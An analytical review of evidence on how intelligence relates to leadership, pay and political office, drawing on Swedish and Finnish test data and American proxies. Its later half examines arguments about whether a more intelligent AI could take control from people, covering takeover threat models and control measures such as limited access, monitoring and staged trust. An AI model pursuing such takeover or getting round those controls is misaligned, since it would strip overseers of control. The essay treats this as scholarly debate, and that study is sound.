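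If ratings rose steadily up to an IQ of 100 and were flat above it, the best-fitting quadratic for managers with this average and spread of IQ would peak at about 119 and then decline. That curve would look much like the published one, even though higher intelligence would not have lowered any manager's rating.

Simonsohn proposes instead fitting one straight line to the low scores and another to the high ones, and accepting a downturn only if the first line clearly rises and the second clearly falls. Antonakis and colleagues reported no such test, and their sample is probably too small for it. Among the 38 managers who scored above 120, the correlation between intelligence and ratings would have to be about −0.32 or stronger to be statistically significant, even before allowing for differences between companies and countries.

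Studies of job performance also give little reason to expect a curve. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* cites a meta-analysis in which only 5% to 6% of studies found a curved relation between intelligence and performance, about as many as chance would produce. Antonakis and colleagues reply that most studies are too small to detect a curve and do not correct for measurement error, which hides curves more than it hides straight lines. This is a fair reason to look for a peak, but their own study also has the problem of a small sample.

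Selection could also distort the results, because everyone in the sample had already become a manager. A company might promote someone of average intelligence for their social skill, and a brilliant engineer despite poor social skill. Among those promoted, higher intelligence would then go with weaker social skill, which could make a levelling-off look like a decline. Antonakis and colleagues point out that none of the companies used intelligence tests to choose managers, that the scores were roughly normally distributed, and that a narrow range of scores should make a bend harder to find. They also controlled for personality. These points address range restriction better than they address a trade-off between intelligence and social skill, because a personality questionnaire measures social skill only in part.

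### Ratings and results

Even if the decline is real, it is only in what coworkers think of a manager. Antonakis and coauthors stress this point and say that intelligence probably matters a lot for objective results and in senior strategic posts. They attribute the slightly low peak of 120 to the social side of middle management, and note that agreeable managers received much better ratings. They expect a much higher peak, or none, for chief executives, whose work is more about strategy.

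Their main evidence is from American presidents. Simonton's estimates of presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, although the most intelligent presidents tended to win office by the narrowest margins. The sample is small, however, and none of the presidents sat an intelligence test for the study. Historians who admire a president may also tend to think him clever.

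If ratings and results do diverge, companies could lose some of their best candidates for senior posts. HEC Lausanne, the university's business school, points out that promotion often depends on the opinions of subordinates and peers, which may count against people who would excel in a strategic role. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* quotes Paul Sackett, whose work lowered the standard estimate of how well intelligence predicts job performance, as saying it would be wrong to conclude that companies shouldn't hire very intelligent leaders. He thinks researchers should find out what such leaders do that puts people off. Antonakis advises these leaders to use their intelligence to come up with metaphors that persuade and inspire.

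No one seems to have repeated the 2017 study with a larger sample and a test of the followers. But newer experiments have measured how leaders affect a group's results, and they avoid selection bias by assigning leaders at random. In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues put managers in charge of different teams in a laboratory and estimated how much each manager added, after allowing for individuals' skills. A good manager had about twice as much effect on a team's performance as a good worker. Managers did better if they had higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and if they were good at economic decisions.

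People who volunteered to be in charge did worse than managers chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their own social skills. Since wanting to lead doesn't make someone good at it, a study of who emerges as leader may provide little evidence about who should lead.

A later version, *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), emphasises economic decision-making as the strong predictor. This skill probably overlaps with intelligence, so the experiment does not isolate what intelligence adds. An intermediate version, *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), reports that people who did well in the laboratory were more likely to be promoted in their real jobs. At a large retailer, stores whose managers were one SD better sold $4.1 million (25%) more a year. If intelligence correlated at 0.27 with manager quality of this kind, one SD of intelligence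 would correspond to about $1.1 million in extra sales per store each year, so even a modest correlation could matter a good deal to an employer.

These experiments show that intelligence helps leaders on average, but the very brightest could still be less effective. The experiments also suggest how a bright leader might avoid this. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) randomly assigned leaders to a series of human groups and also had them lead teams of AI agents. The leaders whose teams did best had higher fluid and social intelligence, asked more questions, and took turns in conversation more often. The last two habits would help a leader notice when the group had stopped following.

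## How intelligent chief executives, politicians and other elites are

Most leadership studies are of middle managers. Evidence on the people who run large companies and govern countries comes mainly from the Swedish enlistment test, which men took long before anyone could know who would hold such positions.

### Chief executives in Sweden

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with company registers for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of them ran a company with at least five employees in those years. Most of the companies were small, but 148 of the men ran one with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets.

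The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of men for intelligence, the top 8% for noncognitive ability and the top 26% for height. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability received 58% of the weight, intelligence 31% and height 12%. The median large-company head was in the top 5% on this combined measure, higher than on any single trait, because few men do well on all three.

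The average intelligence of these 148 male executives was 1.04 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean, an IQ of about 116. Doctors averaged 1.21 SDs above the mean and engineers 1.02. The executives stood out more in noncognitive ability, averaging 1.30 SDs above the mean, compared with 0.74 for doctors and 0.46 for engineers. Heads of small companies averaged 0.45 SD above the mean in intelligence and 0.60 in noncognitive ability.

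Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. They are clearly not sufficient, because only about one in 800 of the roughly 60,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company ran one. Among all other men, the figure was about one in 16,000, so men with the better combination were about 20 times as likely to get such a job.

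A high cognitive score was not strictly necessary for heading a large company, but an average score made it less likely. About 8% of the large-company heads scored 5 or less, compared with 58% of all men. However, none scored below 4, and about 95% were in the top third of men on the combined measure.

### Pay among chief executives

More intelligent chief executives also earn more. An extra SD of intelligence went with about 13% higher pay, compared with 11% for noncognitive ability and 5% for height, holding the other two traits constant. About half of this extra pay came about because men with better traits ran larger companies.

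The relation between intelligence and pay was close to a straight line. To check whether very high intelligence was a handicap, Adams and colleagues divided the men with the top score of 9 into four groups, each about 1% of the population. A straight line still fitted well. This counts against the kind of decline that Antonakis and colleagues found in middle managers' ratings, although boards may reward different qualities from the ones subordinates like.

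The link is weak, however. The three traits together explained only about 7% of the variance in chief executives' pay, while company size explained about 37%. The traits also explain little of why chief executives earn so much more than other people. In the population as a whole, one SD of intelligence goes with 0.092 more log income, one SD of noncognitive ability with 0.109 and one SD of height with 0.021, after allowing for the higher pay of executives and several professions. For a man with the traits of the average large-company head, the expected advantage is

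1.04 × 0.092 + 1.30 × 0.109 + 0.67 × 0.021 = 0.25

or about 29% more than the average man's income. Heads of large companies actually earn about 12 times as much as other men, a difference of 2.53 in log income. The traits therefore account for about a tenth of the gap.

Chief executives' scores keep rising with pay far above €60,000 a year. This seems to conflict with Keuschnigg and colleagues' finding that average intelligence in Sweden stopped rising with pay at about that level. Both results could be right if many of the best-paid men work in fields such as finance, where professionals earn more than doctors on average but score 0.6 SD lower in intelligence.

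### Politicians in Sweden

Dal Bó and colleagues found that politics attracted more able people in six Swedish elections from 1991 to 2010. Men who stood for a municipal council and lost averaged about 0.26 SD above the population in cognitive score, and men who won a seat averaged 0.47. Mayors averaged 0.68 and members of parliament about 0.84, which corresponds to an IQ of about 113. Some economic models predict the opposite, because able people give up better-paid work to enter politics.

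The table compares politicians with other elites in 2011. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman later used these figures in the debate on AI risk. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and the figures for all men come from the six elections combined.

| Group | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
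| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors and academics score higher than politicians on intelligence, but academics score lower on leadership than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Mayors have the same average scores as the heads of medium-sized companies but earn about a third less.

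Coming from a privileged family seems to explain only part of why politicians score well. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings and found that the gap in cognitive score was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. For leadership scores, it was 78%.

A gap of 70% is larger than we would expect even if only a man's own score affected his chance of winning office. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.45, the siblings of a high-scoring group should average 45% of the group's advantage, which leaves a gap of 55%. The larger gap suggests that, among men with the same score, those from modest families are somewhat more likely to win office. Other results from the study also suggest this. Councillors' fathers had almost the same distribution of incomes as other fathers. Councillors with fathers in the bottom quarter of incomes scored 0.50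 SD higher than other men of similar background, while those with fathers in the top quarter scored 0.39 SD higher.

Parliament is less representative. About 24% of its members had fathers in the highest class of white-collar jobs, compared with 10% of the population.

### What an average of 0.84 SD implies

Sweden has 349 members of parliament and about seven million adults. Suppose that everyone has some level of political success, that success is normally distributed, and that the members of parliament are the 349 people with the most. One adult in 20,000 is then a member. The cutoff is about 3.9 SDs above the mean, and the members average about 4.1. By the rule used earlier for top earners, their average intelligence should be r times 4.1, so

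r = 0.84 / 4.1 ≈ 0.2

That is only 4% of the variance in political success. But under the same assumptions, someone with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely to enter parliament as someone with an IQ of 100.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone competes. Most people never try to enter parliament, and the calculation treats them as if they had tried and failed. If the real contest is smaller, and the contestants have the same average intelligence as the population, the implied correlation is higher:

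| Number of people competing for 349 seats | Average success of the winners | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 4.1 SDs above the mean | 0.20 |
| 50,000 | 2.8 SDs above the mean | 0.30 |
| 3,490 | 1.8 SDs above the mean | 0.48 |

About 50,000 people stand for municipal councils at each election, and most members of parliament have served on one. But these candidates average about 0.3 SD above the population in intelligence, so members of parliament are only about 0.5 SD above them. This gives a correlation of about 0.19 among the candidates, close to the original estimate. The correlation would be 0.48 if only ten people of average intelligence seriously competed for each seat.

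The calculation also assumes that the relation stays linear to the end of the scale and that the cognitive scores of men born from 1951 to 1980 represent those of all members. It treats parliament as a single national contest, although parties fill seats from regional lists that they try to balance by sex, age and background. It does not correct for measurement error.

The same method gives a correlation of about 0.27 between intelligence and becoming the head of a large Swedish company. The correlation is about 0.33 for noncognitive ability and roughly 0.4 for the three traits combined.

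### Politicians in Finland

Swedish parties largely decide which of their candidates win seats, but Finnish voters choose individual candidates. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (2025), Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues asked whether voters also favour able people. They compared the army test scores of men who stood in Finnish municipal elections between 1996 and 2017 with those of other men.

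Winning candidates scored 0.35 SD above the population average on verbal reasoning, 0.33 on arithmetic and 0.12 on visual puzzles. Losing candidates were also above average, but by less. Jokela and colleagues describe the pattern for general intelligence as very similar to Sweden's, although the gaps on these separate tests look somewhat smaller. In a smaller sample from national elections, members of parliament scored slightly higher than local politicians on the cognitive tests and considerably higher on the personality test.

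The local winners differed from other men at least as much in personality as in intelligence. They scored 0.44 SD higher in leadership motivation (the wish to take charge and influence people) and 0.41 SD higher in dutifulness, which includes honesty. Unlike the Swedish leadership score, the Finnish personality test covers all conscripts, but it relies on self-reports. Future politicians might have been more eager to make a good impression, though the groups differed only very slightly on a scale designed to detect this.

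### American elites and the limits of proxies

Researchers rarely have test scores for American leaders, so Wai (2013), in *Investigating America's elite*, used the schools they attended instead. He counted people as probably in the top 1% of ability if they had attended one of 29 colleges where the median student scored at least 1400 out of 1600 on the SAT, or a similarly selective graduate school.

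| Group | Attended an elite school | Attended Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 45.0% | 11.3% |
| Senators | 41.0% | 12.0% |
| Federal judges | 40.9% | 11.9% |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | 38.6% | 13.2% |
| House of Representatives | 20.6% | 6.6% |

The share of Fortune 500 chief executives who attended elite schools has changed little. Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015) reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Wai and Heiner Rindermann, which reports shares between 37.5% and 41.0% at four points from 1996 to 2014.

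In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Wai said that people in the top 1% of ability were over-represented among American billionaires by a factor of 45. This restates the finding that 45% of the billionaires were in the top 1%, which depends entirely on treating everyone from an elite school as a member of that group.

Wai acknowledges that elite colleges admit some athletes and children of former students with lower scores, and that some very able people choose cheaper colleges. He thinks these errors roughly cancel out, but there is little reason to expect this among the rich and powerful, who may be especially likely to come from families with money or connections to a college. Also, half of a college's students score below its median. Most importantly, an elite degree brings contacts and prestige that can help a graduate become a chief executive or a judge, so attendance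 reflects these advantages as well as intelligence.

The Swedish scores suggest Wai's estimate for chief executives is too high. If 38.6% of them were in the top 1% for IQ, and their scores varied as widely as the population's, their average IQ would be about 131. The heads of large Swedish companies average about 116, and only 17% are in the top 4%. Fortune 500 companies are larger, which may explain some of the 15-point difference, but probably not all of it. Wai's data are better evidence that American elites come disproportionately from a few schools than that they are exceptionally intelligent.

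The estimates for American presidents are even less reliable. In *Presidential IQ, openness, intellectual brilliance, and leadership*, Simonton (2006) estimated IQs for all 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. He started with IQ estimates that Catharine Cox published in 1926 for eight of them, ratings of "intellectual brilliance" for 39, and ratings of openness to experience for 32. He then filled in the missing values statistically, using the correlations among the three measures.

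These IQ estimates for US presidents are very uncertain. According to the History News Network, the estimates for Warren Harding range from about 108 to 140, a spread of more than two standard deviations. John Quincy Adams has the highest estimates, between 165 and 175. On a modern test, an IQ of 170 would be rarer than one in half a million, far beyond what the test's norms can support. The estimates also partly measure personality, because they draw on openness, which is a personality trait.

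Simonton's ranking of presidents may be more informative than the estimates themselves, since the estimates correlate with historians' judgements of performance. But there are striking exceptions. The Wilson Quarterly's *Smart and Smarter* points out that Adams lost office after one term and that Ulysses S. Grant, who ranked lowest, had won the Civil War.

### Why leaders are not more intelligent

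The Swedish results support the view that other traits matter at least as much as intelligence for reaching top positions. Noncognitive ability had almost twice the weight of intelligence in predicting which men became chief executives, even though the interview used to score it is less reliable than the intelligence test. But all three traits together leave most of the variation in who became a chief executive unexplained.

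Many able men do work other than running companies. About 53,000 men in the study by Adams and colleagues had the top cognitive score of 9. Roughly 7,600 of them were engineers and 2,600 were doctors, while about 1,900 ran a company and only 25 ran a large one. Medical schools admit students largely on their academic record, so doctors' high scores may reflect this selection as much as able people's preference for medicine.

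In Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, Knüpfer suggests that many of the most able people may not want the pressure and uncertainty of being a chief executive. He, Adams and Keloharju are more sceptical of this explanation in their paper, which counts about 18,000 men who had better traits than the median large-company head and already worked in corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. Preferences could be the whole explanation only if a large share of these men were unwilling to run a large company.

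Boards could still be choosing well despite these numbers, because with only 148 posts, many able men will miss out under almost any system. Even if the combined traits correlated at 0.8 with success in business, about 1,300 men would have better traits than the median large-company head.

Family ownership explains some low scores, but mainly in small companies. Heirs who ran a family company scored about 0.3 SD lower on intelligence than the heads of nonfamily companies. Choosing from a small pool of relatives cannot be the only reason, because founders scored almost as low and didn't need anyone to favour them for the job. Companies run by heirs had average assets of 71 million kronor, far below the 10 billion that defines a large company, so heirs can't explain why the heads of large companies aren't more intelligent.

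The people who choose leaders may also fail to pick the ablest. Knüpfer says that boards often look for experience, and Adams and colleagues suggest that a lucky internship or an early contact can give someone experience that a more talented rival never gets. If boards were overlooking valuable intelligence, companies with more intelligent chief executives should perform better. Adams and colleagues studied about 1,700 men who had run at least two companies and found that the three traits had little to do with how the men ran them. More intelligent chief executives had slightly lower operating returns, but this is poor evidence for or against the boards' choices because struggling companies may seek out abler people.

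Close elections provide a better test, because chance largely decides which of two candidates from the same party wins. Jokela and colleagues found that Finnish municipalities had healthier finances when more candidates with high leadership motivation won such contests. The estimates for cognitive ability were in the same direction but not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether voters would gain by choosing more intelligent councillors.

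## The argument that weak returns among people limit what smarter machines could gain

Several writers on AI treat the modest returns to intelligence among people as evidence about machines. They are answering the fear that an AI system much more intelligent than people would take control from them. The argument has four steps:

1. The fear of an AI takeover assumes that greater intelligence brings much greater power.
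2. Among people, greater intelligence brings only a little more income, rank or influence.
3. What holds among people also holds between people and more intelligent machines.
4. So a more intelligent machine need not gain control.

Writers often leave the third step unstated, and the conclusion can mean two things. The weak conclusion is that intelligence alone does not guarantee control. Many very intelligent people work for less intelligent ones, which supports this directly. The strong conclusion is that more intelligent machines would have no decisive advantage over people. It requires the third step to hold across a gap in intelligence that may be far larger than any between two people.

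People still make this argument. *Monday AI Radar 19*, a 2026 newsletter issue, quotes a writer called Dean, who thinks people worried about AI treat intelligence as the only bottleneck on capability because they believe more intelligence could remove any other. Dean considers this false and doubts that any AI system, however intelligent, could enslave or eradicate humanity. The newsletter's author disagrees and expects that a hostile superintelligence would eventually find a way.

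### The evidence from careers

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman centre their case in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022) on the test scores of Swedish politicians and chief executives. They accept that there is more to intelligence than IQ, but use it as a rough measure of people's ability to process large amounts of information quickly, which they expect to be AI's main advantage over people. If that ability were the key to leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of Swedish companies with at least 250 employees average only about 0.85 standard deviations above it. Doctors average 1.2 and earn a third as much as these chief executives.

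The top 0.1% is too strict a test. On the earlier assumption that everyone competes for a seat, members of parliament average about 4.1 SDs above the mean in political success. Their average intelligence would be three SDs above the mean only if intelligence and political success correlated at 3 / 4.1, or 0.73, well above the correlation between intelligence and schooling. Even at a correlation of 0.5, they would average about two SDs. The Swedish test also could not have shown an average of three SDs, because on Barak and Edelman's conversion, even a group of men who all had the top score would be only two SDs above the mean. The scores are good evidence that leadership takes more than information processing, but information processing could still matter a good deal.

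Chief executives' scores also fit that reading poorly. The average rises from 5.8 in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in those with 250 or more, although the heads of larger companies presumably plan further ahead and for more people. But stiffer competition to run larger companies could produce the same pattern.

Barak and Edelman consider in a footnote whether boards fail to hire the most intelligent candidates, so that companies might all do better with more intelligent chief executives. They say this seems an implausible equilibrium when executives are paid so much. Their reasoning appears to be that if extra intelligence raised profits substantially, a board already spending millions would hire a brighter candidate, and its rivals would have to follow.

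The footnote's argument relies on boards being able to recognise what makes a good leader. Weidmann and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this, since people who wanted to manage did worse than managers chosen by lottery. The footnote also doesn't show that boards care little about intelligence. Among Swedish chief executives, an extra standard deviation of intelligence is associated with about 13% higher pay. A board that wants intelligence, social skill and experience in one person will usually have to settle for less than the maximum of each.

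Katja Grace (2022), a researcher on AI risk, reached a similar view from a wider range of examples in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Zagorsky's figures for one year's income in midlife imply almost exactly the same difference for a 30-point gap. By the earlier estimate for permanent income, that gap goes with about twice the income over a working life.

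Grace also points out that elected representatives are more intelligent than average, but that the distribution of their scores is only slightly higher than the general population's. Yet by the earlier estimate, a Swede with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely to enter parliament as one with an IQ of 100.

Some of Grace's other examples are more casual. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and elephants do not rule gnats. Comedians and songwriters, who display their intelligence, become rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world. Mensa is weak evidence, because people may join it for company rather than power. The point about comedians is more interesting, but as Grace says, it may reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

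She sees no theoretical reason why a more intelligent party should gradually overtake one with more money, allies or social standing. Gottfredson's argument about accumulation offers such a reason, since a small advantage that persists over many decisions adds up. But money and allies persist too, and they can grow.

Grace anticipates the reply that people are too alike in ability for their careers to reveal much. She responds with the example of chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. The gap between random moves and amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the spread among people covers between 42% and 83% of the distance from random play to the best human play. This share is large, but chess is only one game, and the calculation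 leaves out play above the best human level.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more sweeping version of the argument in a 2017 essay. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that if the brain alone determined how well people solve problems, those with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. Since they do not, he concluded that "intelligence is not a superpower" and that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring proportionally exceptional power.

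"Proportionally" is hard to interpret here, because IQ points have no true zero. Chollet also understates what exceptional people achieve. Children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 later earned doctorates at about twice the rate of boys in the top 1%. He is right, though, that few of them came to control very much.

### Why better analysis may help less over long horizons

Barak and Edelman offer a reason why intelligence might matter less for leaders than for engineers. Others can judge an engineer's work on its own merits, for example by testing the stability of a bridge design before anyone builds it. The head of a company or country chooses a strategy whose value may not be clear for years. Over that time, the world is chaotic in the loose sense that small differences now lead to large ones later. In weather forecasting, complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin a few days ahead,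 but at long range even the best do little better than a simple rule of thumb.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let ε be the error in a forecaster's picture of the present, let the error double every d months, and let the forecast become useless once the error reaches E. The forecast is then useful for

T = d · log₂(E / ε)

months. If errors double every month and the forecaster starts with 1% of the error that would make the forecast useless, T is 6.6 months. For a forecaster who starts a thousand times more accurately, it is 16.6 months. The thousandfold improvement has bought only ten more months.

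For this reason, Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An AI adviser could suggest a decision, such as selling at a loss, and explain how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. People would then decide. An AI chief executive would follow a long plan that nobody else could check, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after searching a huge tree of possible moves. They doubt that a sensible board would trust such a system blindly, and they think unexpected events would upset most elaborate plans.

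They also argue that people will not face advanced AI unaided, so the fair comparison is between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI. If AI is useful mostly for short-term work, the company with the human chief executive gets nearly all of the benefit. In their view, AI could take control only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful than other AI systems in several key fields.

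Part of Barak and Edelman's 2022 argument is about training AI systems rather than evidence from people. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004% get through 1,000. They considered this a fundamental obstacle, but better training methods could reduce it, for example by rewarding progress along the way.

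Unpredictability limits success less than it limits forecasts, because a leader can revise a plan as events unfold. A leader who notices a change first may benefit from it even if nobody could have predicted it. Ten more months of foresight could also be decisive against a rival who lacks them. A struggle for control is a competitive task, and Grace points out that in such tasks the value of doing better depends on the opponent, so the returns need not shrink.

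In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to particular tasks. Computers far outplay people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan contrasts the computational limits people face in chess with intrinsic limits in writing and with limits of knowledge in medical research, where thinking faster does not by itself supply the missing knowledge.

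Forecasting is one of their main examples. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening and that nobody can know more than that. The Brier score penalises forecasters by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 70% has an average penalty of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and someone who says 60% has one of 0.22. No amount of intelligence can get below 0.21 without new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this limit in geopolitics, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than such people, especially in teams with simple tools. AI's record in forecasting contests can test this directly.

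Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that greater intelligence would help much in persuading people to act against their own interests. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone knows how soon an advantage in intelligence stops helping. The example proves less than they suggest, because people still decide where the dog lives and what it eats.

### Power that comes from tools and society

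Chollet argued that very intelligent people have modest achievements because their circumstances limit them. In passages that MIRI quotes, he imagined a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. He thought that modern surroundings, though richer, still limit what people can achieve. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today.

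How much a bottleneck matters depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and someone thinks k times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If half of a project's time is spent thinking and the other half on experiments, building and waiting for other people, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the pace. If thinking takes up 99% of the time, the pace could rise a hundredfold. Chollet's argument is therefore much stronger for clinical trials than for proving theorems. This calculation treats the other work as fixed, although a better thinker might need fewer experiments.

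Grace argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes largely from other people's intelligence. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on discoveries made after Archimedes, not because he was cleverer.

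If most technology comes from society, someone twice as intelligent as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology already for sale, not technology that is twice as good. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. We should not expect an AI system slightly more intelligent than a person to match such a project alone.

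People's power also depends on the standing that society grants them, such as whether they are citizens, whether employers pay them and whether others listen to them. An AI system could learn a great deal from the internet, but its owners might keep everything it earned, and people could deny it property and legal rights. Its power would depend partly on what people allowed.

Shared knowledge can also explain weak returns among people, even if intelligence is powerful. Bright and average people in the same country use the same roads, medicines and computers, so their lives differ less than the lives of people in two societies with different technology. Comparing individuals therefore doesn't show what a whole society of more intelligent minds could build. Grace accepts this, and thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and working together, and that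 AI with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop using the word "intelligence" in this debate and to separate capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can change the climate. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, which now include AI. They see AI more as adding to what people can do than as making people obsolete.

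In the usual account of the danger, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Many people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting the systems' power. An organisation can give a system access only to what its task requires and monitor what it does. It can also let the system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable with minor ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly would not get a more responsible job.

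This argument depends much less than the others on what intelligence does for people's careers. Even if IQ brought people great wealth, an organisation could still refuse to give a capable machine access to its bank account. The argument depends instead on organisations keeping such limits when a rival may gain by dropping them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces and regulation to keep limits in place in most cases, but their analysis excludes military AI.

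### How far each author goes

| Author | Conclusion | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Strong: AI will not rapidly make itself superhuman and overtake civilisation | Civilisation as a whole may eventually build superhuman AI |
| Barak and Edelman | Strong: AI with long-term goals will probably have no significant advantage over people who use other AI | They consider their claims more likely true than false |
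| Grace | Weak: greater intelligence need not win out over other advantages | She still considers the risk of human extinction from AI a reasonable concern |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong: AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI | People have to maintain control over how they deploy it |

MIRI calls Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it under a softer title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay and the later Swedish argument are not entirely independent, since Boaz Barak (2017) discussed the essay on his blog, in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, within days of MIRI's reply.

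Barak has since put his view differently. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he claimed that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's. This is still optimistic, but someone could accept it while granting that such a system would have a large advantage. He also claimed that the problem of AI safety will not solve itself. In *State of AI safety* (2026), he wrote that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially. By then he was at OpenAI, according to *AI #162*.

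Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their position but not withdrawn it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. They also say the limit on forecasting is not fixed, because better data and training can improve forecasts. They expect people with new tools to improve along with AI.

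They add that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. The words "and should be" make this claim partly a recommendation. The claim also makes their view hard to refute with test results, and they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They say AI agents capable enough to transform whole fields of work would challenge it more, and they plan to turn their project for testing agents into an early warning of that.

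## Why the human range may say little about minds far above it

Critics of the argument from careers mostly accept its evidence but dispute its often unstated assumption that what holds among people also holds between people and far more intelligent machines. They think people differ too little in intelligence for their careers to show what a large difference would do.

### The narrow-range reply

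The best-known version of this argument is in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The two men's brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, so he thinks they differ only by small adjustments, and far less than either differs from a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing in 2006, objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

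In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) had already linked the idea to intelligence testing. He compared the general factor of intelligence to a measure of millimetre differences in height among giants, because it describes how people differ from one another but not what they all have and lizards lack.

He also thinks minds could be much more intelligent than Einstein's, because evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and arguing over food. The brain has trillions of synapses, yet it struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, but nobody has nearly that many.

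This is a good argument that much better minds are possible, but it is less informative about how much power they would have. Yudkowsky's line shows distances between brain designs, and nobody knows how to convert those into standard deviations of income or influence. In a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treats the returns on investing in better thinking as a set of open questions.

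Readers replied similarly to Barak and Edelman. One wrote that even if luck and charisma decide who succeeds among people two to five standard deviations above the mean, intelligence could still bring large gains far beyond that range. One of the two authors agreed that they could not rule out a sudden change at, say, an IQ of 1,000, but saw no evidence for it. He argued that computing has only one such threshold, universality, beyond which a machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory.

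Universality does not guarantee speed, however. A person with pencil and paper can in principle run any program, but at one step a second, they would need about 32 years to do what a computer performing a billion steps a second does in one second.

Another reader objected to the argument from chaos. Weather stays within its usual range whatever happens today, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries. A planner who steadily accumulates both can therefore expect to be ahead in ten years without predicting any particular event.

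### How spread changes a correlation

The narrow-range reply has a statistical core that does not depend on anyone's picture of the scale. Suppose each SD of intelligence adds b SDs of success, and everything else that affects success has a variance of 1 − b². In a population where intelligence varies k times as widely, the correlation is

r = bk / √(b²k² + 1 − b²)

The table shows the result when b is 0.2.

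| Spread of intelligence, compared with people today | Correlation with success | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.20 | 4% |
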